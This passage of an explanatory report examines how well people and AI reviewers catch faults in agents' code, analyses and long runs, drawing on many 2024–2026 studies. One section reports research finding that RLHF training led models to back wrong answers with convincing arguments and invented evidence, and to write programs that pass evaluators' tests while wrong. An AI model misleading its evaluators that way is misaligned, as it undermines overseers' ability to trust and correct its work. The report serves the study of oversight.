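A reviewer needs more craft skill or domain knowledge to catch a fault like that, but a little more may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, the better a model was at solving the problems, the better it was at checking answers. On hard problems, more capable checkers did little or no better. When checking strong models' answers, GPT-4o had little advantage over a much smaller model. All the checkers were older AI models, so the pattern may not hold for people.

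Experience with human mistakes may also help less than it used to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make research errors that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify. An experienced reviewer who knows which mistakes junior colleagues usually make would still have to learn which ones a particular agent makes.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

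Training that rewards work for looking right can make faults harder to spot, as Wentworth warned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training rewards the AI for outputs that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affected human evaluators, using small models from 2023.

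The researchers recruited 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The answers came from models trained with either a reward model built for this task or one based on general human preferences. For programming, they imitated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. The table's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve.

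| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Detection rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When answering questions, it backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

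A later attempt to reproduce the experiment casts serious doubt on the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of a realistic design. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

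They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has shown how much that affected the result. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes AI more misleading. They do suggest that a model can get better at seeming right when it can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't depend on it. That could happen again if companies train agents on work that their evaluators can't check.

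Other studies partly support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction, with more than 80% of responses getting the top rating, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and the use of true statements to mislead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. Persuasive AI explanations in radiology raise the same concern. To avoid being swayed by a persuasive explanation, reviewers need enough knowledge and time to check it against something else, such as the original passage or the payment company's records.

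### More work, and less familiar work

Tripling the number of changes doesn't by itself make each one harder to review, but it cuts the time for each to a third if the shop keeps its reviewing hours the same. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how effort affected an AI reviewer's ability to catch errors planted in financial summaries. The reviewer could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine.

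A reviewer with 300 look-ups can make three for each of 100 summaries or one for each of 300. On these figures, spreading them over the larger number would cut the detection rate from 48% to 32%, even if the reviewer's knowledge stayed the same. Knowledge still helps a reviewer decide where to look. With one look-up, the AI reviewer found the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. Human reviewers may perform differently, but the growing volume of AI-written code puts them under similar pressure.

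When agents start working in fields their reviewers don't know, overseeing them takes a different kind of expertise. If the shop's agent starts preparing tax returns, its payment engineer can't make up for not knowing tax by spending longer on each review. The shop needs someone who knows tax, perhaps for only a few hours a month. A company whose agents work in ten fields may therefore need more kinds of experts, but not more hours of their time in total.

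In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They expected the questions to be difficult for anyone without specialist knowledge. Each question had two possible answers. Participants got 55% right on their own, barely better than guessing, and 71% right after questioning an AI model. The AI's first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting them all.

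### When no review beats expert review

Each participant faced one question on which the AI's first answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer. But their overall score of 71% means that they must also have ended up with the wrong answer in about 100 cases where the AI had been right. As an AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

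Agent B's reviewer, who catches 4.8 faults and raises 14.4 false alarms, could have the same problem. If the shop revises every flagged change, and a third of the unnecessary revisions introduce a new fault, review adds as many faults as it removes. An expert would probably raise fewer false alarms and make better fixes, but expert review would still help less as real faults became rarer.

Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that adding a reviewer is most likely to help when the reviewer knows more than the AI about the task.

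Review can also cost more than it saves. If reviewing a change costs £20 and catches 40% of faults, each fault caught costs £1,250 when 4% of changes are faulty and £12,500 when 0.4% are. If an expert charges £60 per change and catches 80%, each additional fault caught costs £2,500 at the higher fault rate and £25,000 at the lower one. Spending that much to catch a misaligned button would be a waste, but it might be worthwhile for a fault that charges thousands of customers twice. A falling fault rate therefore weakens the case for expert review only if the remaining faults don't become much more harmful.

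The shop would also have to know that faults were rare. If a perfect reviewer checked 300 randomly chosen changes and found no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If the reviewer catches only 40% of faults, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Even a company that wants to stop reviewing most changes therefore needs someone who is good at finding faults to establish that they are rare enough.

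## Who can review AI-written code?

Software companies record who wrote each change to their code, who approved it and how long approval took. Those records make programming a good place to study how agents' growing output affects the people who check it.

Programmers save their work as commits, small bundles of related changes that they can undo later. When a piece of work is ready, the programmer or agent submits the commits as a pull request. One or more colleagues read the changed lines, comment and ask for revisions until somebody merges the request into the main code or rejects it. Later, the team packages the code as a release, the version users get.

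A colleague reviewing the online shop's new payment code would look for outright mistakes, such as a missing identifier that lets a customer pay twice. They would also check whether the change does what the shop wanted, fits the rest of the system and has tests for the cases that matter. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists less obvious purposes of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code around the team.

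Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review used to keep up with demand because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code much faster than anyone can read it.

### More code and more hours of review

In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) reports that over a year at Meta, significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 106%, while changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and reviewers in some large groups face thousands of pending reviews.

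Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied how companies respond, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, the researchers could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. In the August version of the paper, they estimated that agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but found no significant increase in finished work.

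The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises that version's estimates of what happens after a firm adopts agents.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
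| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Reported bugs per developer | No significant change |

If the labour figures represent hours, an engineer who used to code for 30 hours a week and review for five would now code for about 23 and review for about seven. Total hours would fall for this engineer, and would rise only at a firm that already spent more than about half as long on review as on coding. The clearest change is in how engineers spend their time. The August version found no significant change in the number of engineers, though it could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

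Woodruff concludes that review has become more rigorous, and the extra comments support that. But review labour rose by almost exactly as much as lines of code, which suggests reviewers put about as much effort into each line as before. They may be finding more to object to because the code is worse. Much of the delay is also waiting time, since the average change sits 59.9% longer before anyone starts reviewing it.

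Bug reports didn't rise, which is encouraging. But Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages. One engineer the researchers interviewed said that AI-written code had caused outages at their company, which now requires senior approval for such code.

The evidence from public code is less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with traceable AI use and by 54% on other changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in their sample from GitHub, a site where programmers share code,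 got no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

Agents may not be the cause of the decline, though. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that reviews by 669 developers became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same thing happened among 228 developers on projects without agents.

If weaker review let many more faults through, programmers should have more to fix afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for this at a company that had told its engineers to double their output. Engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

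*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merged changes introduced bugs less often when agents wrote them than when people did, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four stages of a project. The agents may also have had easier tasks. Both studies can count only faults that somebody has noticed, so they would miss the subtle ones that worry people most.

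### Who already knows the code

Woodruff also reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. He compares this with 17.2% for reviewers chosen at random. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews by people who did not know the code.

A proper baseline would be how often a randomly chosen colleague would know the code. That would be always in a team of five who all work on the same program, but only one time in 20 in a firm of 200 engineers where ten know it. A figure of 82.8% would therefore mean a strong preference for familiar reviewers in the firm, but not in the team.

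Even without that comparison, the figure shows that these firms rarely give reviews to strangers. It doesn't show that strangers would do worse, because authors may just ask the colleagues they work with. Still, Woodruff is probably right that a firm can't clear a backlog quickly by hiring. Even an excellent new engineer may need months to learn how the parts of a large system depend on one another.

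### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code ends up in released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

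The researchers explain this with a model in which AI output is worth little without human effort at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage where both matter equally, the standard formula is:

output = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

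Here *A* is the amount of AI-written code and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If *A* doubles while *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if *A* grows without limit, output never rises by more than 26%. The example assumes equal weights for simplicity, but it shows why writing code ever faster soon stops helping much.

The gap between commits and releases reflects more than review, however, because people also decide which features to finish and when to launch them. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but judging by ratings and downloads, people did not spend more time using new apps.

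The bottleneck gives companies a reason to cut review. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model predicts software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. He worries that firms will respond by approving more changes automatically. That would shorten approval times even if nobody understood the changes any better.

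### Reviewers turn to design and intent

Newman and colleagues studied reviewers at a large multinational software company, interviewing 24 developers and receiving 2,590 survey responses in summer 2026. Only 322 people answered the questions about how their own reviewing had changed. Of those, 71% said they had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

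Some interviewees welcomed the shift, because AI tools cleared up small mistakes before a person looked at the code. Others had little choice, since they had too much code to read line by line. Reviewers also had to work out what a change was for when its author didn't know. One interviewee described asking authors why they hadn't done something differently. They replied that the AI had done it that way and they had left it.

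The survey asked how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether those problems had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

| Problem | Meet it at least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code breaks conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 33% | 34% |
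| The code is subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appear across changes | 23% | 24% | 32% |

Reviewers still seem to face some low-level problems with AI-written code, since about as many people said that unconventional code had become more common as said it had become less common. Subtle errors seem to have become more common. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people nearly always viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging the fix. Interviewees said that such changes can pass every test, and that a reviewer needs to know the product to see what else they will affect.

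Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work less closely, but a colleague's reputation means less when an agent may have written the code. One interviewee said every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that even when automated tests had passed, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without more explanation. The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated this difference. The reluctance was not mainly among less experienced reviewers.

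Newman and colleagues asked reviewers which measures had helped most, and let each person choose two. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own work first (27%), followed by giving reviewers more information about the author's intent (26%) and writing down what people know about the code but have never documented (19%). Only 10% chose training or knowledge-sharing sessions, although few had seen their teams try these. The popular measures mostly move work to authors or make local knowledge easier to pass on.

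These are opinions about what helps, and nobody planted errors to see who would catch them. A reviewer who concentrates on design may feel more useful while missing more faults in the details. The company also had unusually easy access to AI tools, so its reviewers may have adapted sooner than most.

### What AI reviewers can take over

Of the people surveyed, 82% had used AI to help them review. Most of those asked about its effects thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who didn't, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. So AI review may help each person but still leave the company with more code than its reviewers can handle.

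AI reviewers can now find many bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on real bugs from GitHub projects. Its benchmark gives equal weight to bugs that people caught before merging and bugs that came to light only afterwards, so human reviewers score 50% by design. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, scored 71.9% with its five most important findings for each change.

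Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through but missed 20.4% of the bugs they had caught. Together, people and AI would catch 82.1%, which is the average of 100% for the bugs people had already caught and 64.2% for the rest. That total excludes bugs that nobody ever found.

In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked AI models to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of code the same models had written, all of which had proven flaws. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. They evidently knew enough to avoid many of the flaws but didn't use that knowledge when writing the code. Because the test included no secure code, it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

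These results weaken the case for having skilled programmers search every change for common bugs, but they don't remove the need for programmers, who still have to recognise when the AI reviewer is wrong. In the survey, 54% of respondents said that AI reviewers missed important issues at least half the time. Interviewees also described AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, and said that code authors sometimes introduced new problems by following them.

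### Can people without a programming background direct an agent?

The strongest case for needing less craft skill comes from people who use agents to build things themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

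An AI model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applied to the task, not the person's job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python, but knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce, could count as an expert.

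AI models also judged from the transcript whether the person had achieved the goal. A session counted as a verified success only if it also had at least one firm sign, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the person's explicit confirmation.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success in 4% of them and experts in 15%. A background in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

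Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem, not on whether they have trained in coding, and that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit. This is plausible, but the evidence has several problems.

The expertise rating and the success rating come from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run tests may get a higher expertise rating for asking, and is also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as proof of success. This could produce a gap in success ratings between novices and others even if their knowledge made no difference.

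As an invented example, suppose that half of 1,000 people ask for tests. The model rates 60% of those who ask, and 20% of those who don't, above novice. Verified success depends only on asking, and happens 40% of the time for people who ask and 15% for those who don't. People rated above novice would then succeed 34% of the time and novices 23%, and that gap would come entirely from how the model rates them. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value and subject, but that would not remove this problem.

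Experts may ask for tests because they know what can go wrong, but a company could teach novices this habit in an afternoon or build it into the agent. If habits like this explain much of the experts' advantage, novices could catch up without learning much about the subject.

The rating also mixes kinds of expertise. Anthropic's example of an expert shows deep knowledge of the codebase and its technical environment, which is local knowledge and probably craft skill too. So the study can't clearly separate an accountant's understanding of accounting from an engineer's understanding of software. Occupation isn't a good measure of craft skill either, since many scientists and analysts write code.

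Most importantly for review, a successful session can still produce faulty code. If the shop's payments manager had Claude Code rewrite the checkout and committed the code after one trial purchase, the session could count as a verified success even if the code still had the double-charging fault. The study measured whether people got what they asked for, but many of the worst faults involve things nobody thought to ask about.

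### Who notices security flaws?

Security flaws test this directly, because insecure software can still do everything its user asked. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them use an AI assistant on programming tasks. The instructions did not mention security, but some tasks involved obvious risks, such as letting users update their own profiles.

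None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the AI, though they had just been discussing it. Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and learned from its answer about a type of attack he hadn't considered.

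The researchers conclude that experience did not reliably predict who would do well, but the study was too small to tell. No participant had worked for more than five years, so the study didn't compare beginners with veterans. Four of the 14 participants had started their careers since 2024. Neither of the two successful developers was among them, but that would happen about half the time by chance.

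The results suggest that professional training isn't enough if people don't think to use it. Participants may have been less careful because nobody was going to use the code, and one said he would not have been satisfied with the same result at work. But Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In another experiment they cite, by Serafini and colleagues, developers often trusted insecure AI suggestions, but security prompts and guidelines made them less likely to use insecure code.

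People who can't program also have trouble judging whether software is secure. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) looks at software that people build by describing what they want to an agent, often without reading the code. It argues that users without security expertise are poorly placed to assess the security of a design or detect flaws in it. That seems right for the profile fault, which the developer found by reading the code and understanding how logins work.

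But a non-programmer could have asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, as the other developer did. A company can make that question part of every review. The models in *Broken by Default* recognised about four in five of the flaws in their own code when asked. Programming skill would still matter for finding the rest and for judging whether a proposed fix works.

### More knowledge of the system, less routine checking

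Code review now requires more knowledge of the particular codebase. Companies are spending more hours on review, most of them worked by people who already know the code, and subtle errors often depend on how one part of a system affects another. Good documentation can give new reviewers and the agents themselves some of that knowledge. But it takes effort to maintain, and one developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues complained that agents sometimes followed documented decisions more strictly than the team had intended.

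Domain knowledge also matters more, because an agent can quickly write a lot of competent code that solves the wrong problem. The evidence for this is weaker and comes mainly from reviewers' own accounts and Anthropic's ratings of expertise. But the claim fits the experience of David Benchi, a Stripe engineer who begins a review by asking what should happen to the money.

Reviewers need less programming skill to enforce style and find common bugs, because AI tools can do much of that work. They need as much skill as before, and perhaps more, to find faults that testing is unlikely to reveal, such as security flaws and mistakes in how a program handles a failure. A company may therefore need programmers to spend fewer hours on routine checks, but it still needs some who are good enough to find what the tools miss.

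A review takes less craft skill when the result would expose a mistake. The shop's payments manager could reasonably use an agent to write a script that adds up last month's refunds, because he can compare the total with the bank statement. He shouldn't be the only person to approve the code that charges customers, because he can't read it and a trial purchase wouldn't expose a double charge.

If the shop could have only one reviewer for that code, it should choose an engineer who knows its systems. The engineer can ask the manager how refunds and declined cards should work. The manager could ask an AI to explain the code, but he couldn't independently check whether the explanation was right.

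## Can people check analyses, plans and long agent runs?

The online shop's payments manager can compare a refund total with the bank statement. If he asks an agent why refunds went up, the agent might drop some incomplete records, compare two periods and conclude that slow deliveries were to blame. He can't check that explanation against a bank statement. Any of the agent's choices could be wrong without producing an error message or making the conclusion sound less convincing.

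Programmers can run code to see whether it behaves as intended. An agent's analysis usually involves code too, but that code can run perfectly even when the analysis is wrong. *PHYRD* (2026), a test of AI systems on theoretical physics, warns that neither code that runs nor numbers that agree can establish that an argument is valid. A proof checker can confirm validity, but only if somebody has put the argument into a formal language.

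Long runs are also hard to search. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. If one message contained a mistake, a reviewer who read 18 at random would have a one in five chance of reading that message, and might still miss the mistake.

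### Reading an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check logs of an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser and records its steps and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

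In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or ask for changes. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
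| Work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents could get a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

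The participants already knew where they lived, so they needed no training to correct the agent, but most didn't realise that it had made an assumption.

In the second study, participants judged finished work using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the others. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

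People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have contributed to this, because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent had carried out each one properly.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and had about five minutes for each answer. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

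| | Ordinary log | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. People caught wrong answers about 15% faster with the new one, though this could be chance because there were so few participants. They also felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that the researchers based the specification on the agent's own log. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick next to that requirement.

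Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have evened out the results. It also means the reviewers had the craft skill for these tasks, yet they still missed almost half the errors. The studies didn't compare experts with novices, so they can't show how much more an expert would catch in a specialised analysis. They do suggest that a clearer display won't make up for missing knowledge, especially if the agent supplies the display's content.

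### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Checking the plan first seems like an easy way to avoid reading the log, because a plan is short and changing it takes less effort than redoing the work. Participants in the first study used the planning stage to add their own preferences.

However, a plan can't list assumptions that become necessary only during the run. The aquarium agent had to guess the youth price only after it failed to find one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that many such decisions come up at points nobody can predict during planning, and that asking the user about all of them would be too burdensome. They also cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not lead those users to trust agents appropriately.

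None of the three Magentic-UI studies measured how many faulty plans people caught before a run began. The first study's results don't separate planning from watching and correcting. It is therefore unclear how much better an expert would be at catching faulty plans.

People can also write more of the plan themselves. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do its routine analyses. Its researchers argued about how much of the method to put in the instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

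Whoever writes a maximal prompt has to know the method and guess where an agent might depart from it. In the case described earlier, where the agent used one fly to represent the whole group, an instruction to average each fly's speed first could have prevented the mistake. But the researchers discovered that shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With detailed instructions, the expert does some of the work before the run but still has to look for surprises afterwards.

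### What the fly researchers looked at

The laboratory's researchers examined the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents work. They relied on a few quick checks to tell whether an analysis still made sense.

One task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. Software records the position of each leg tip in every frame of a video. The agent then has to turn these positions into speeds, smooth out the noise and apply a rule, such as counting a leg as swinging when it moves faster than 20 millimetres per second. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because a fly also moves its legs to groom itself.

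The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, starts by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. Ryo needed to know how flies walk to devise this check, but once he had explained it, an assistant with no training in biology could probably use it.

Some errors don't show up in the plot. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame and describe the wrong moment. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the graph looks plausible, so a biologist who had never programmed would have little reason to suspect a problem. Checking a single analysis could therefore take knowledge of fly behaviour, programming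 and the laboratory's own methods.

This is a close study of one laboratory, and it doesn't report how many faults the researchers missed. The researchers had also designed the tasks and set the range of acceptable answers. A scientist using an agent to find something new would have no such range to check the result against.

Passi and Singh recommend that companies building agents let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also recommend showing the cues that matter for the task instead of everything the agent did. The interface in the third Magentic-UI study linked requirements to steps, but people did not catch more errors with it, which is a reason for caution about this advice. Ryo's plot is more promising because it lets him check the result against something he knows independently of the agent.

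Their other recommendations are that organisations using agents should identify what domain expertise a review needs, and give reviewers the time, training and authority to stop an agent or demand a rerun. The organisations should also secure access to the logs in advance, and treat a faulty method as an incident even if the answer looks right.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, other specialists review it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) compared these reviews with ones written by AI. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

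The table compares three AI models with the human reviewers the scientists considered the best and worst for each paper. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Good on all three counts |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
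| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged almost nine. That may have helped the AI reviewers by letting them leave out minor points.

About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. The AI reviewers' attention to statistics and source code particularly impressed the scientists. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of a calculation the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism said they didn't regularly read the code because it would take too long, so the AI reviewer's advantage there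 was mainly that it did the tedious work.

The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. This was true, but the scientist explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the research, keeps that material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias, but the paper included an equation to correct for it. A careful reader could reject the second criticism by finding the equation, but would need to know how particle physicists work to reject the first.

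These models date from late 2025, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained. Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another's review. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on how much it mattered. The ratings therefore partly reflect what each scientist considers important.

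*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour between AI and human reviewers of 72 data analyses by graduate students. Four AI reviewers, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found plausible errors that the human reviewers missed, including code that ran normally but calculated the wrong quantity. In one kind of error, students tested their method on simulated data when they meant to use real data. But all four AI reviewers missed 271 problems that the human reviewers raised, and more than half of those concerned the meaning of the statistics or the quality of the argument.

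In the shop's refund analysis, an AI reviewer might notice that the agent had counted some refunds twice. It would be less likely to know that the shop had changed its returns policy that month, unless somebody told it. AI review can save much of the technical work of checking an analysis, but a human reviewer still needs domain and local knowledge to judge the conclusion.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

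Experts also make mistakes in the answers they use to judge AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 each.

The researchers had first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case.

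*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports many more errors of this kind. Physicists examined 152 questions, from three sets of physics problems, that an AI model had apparently failed on every attempt. In 148 cases, the question, the reference answer or the grading was at fault. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, (√6/18)*P*.

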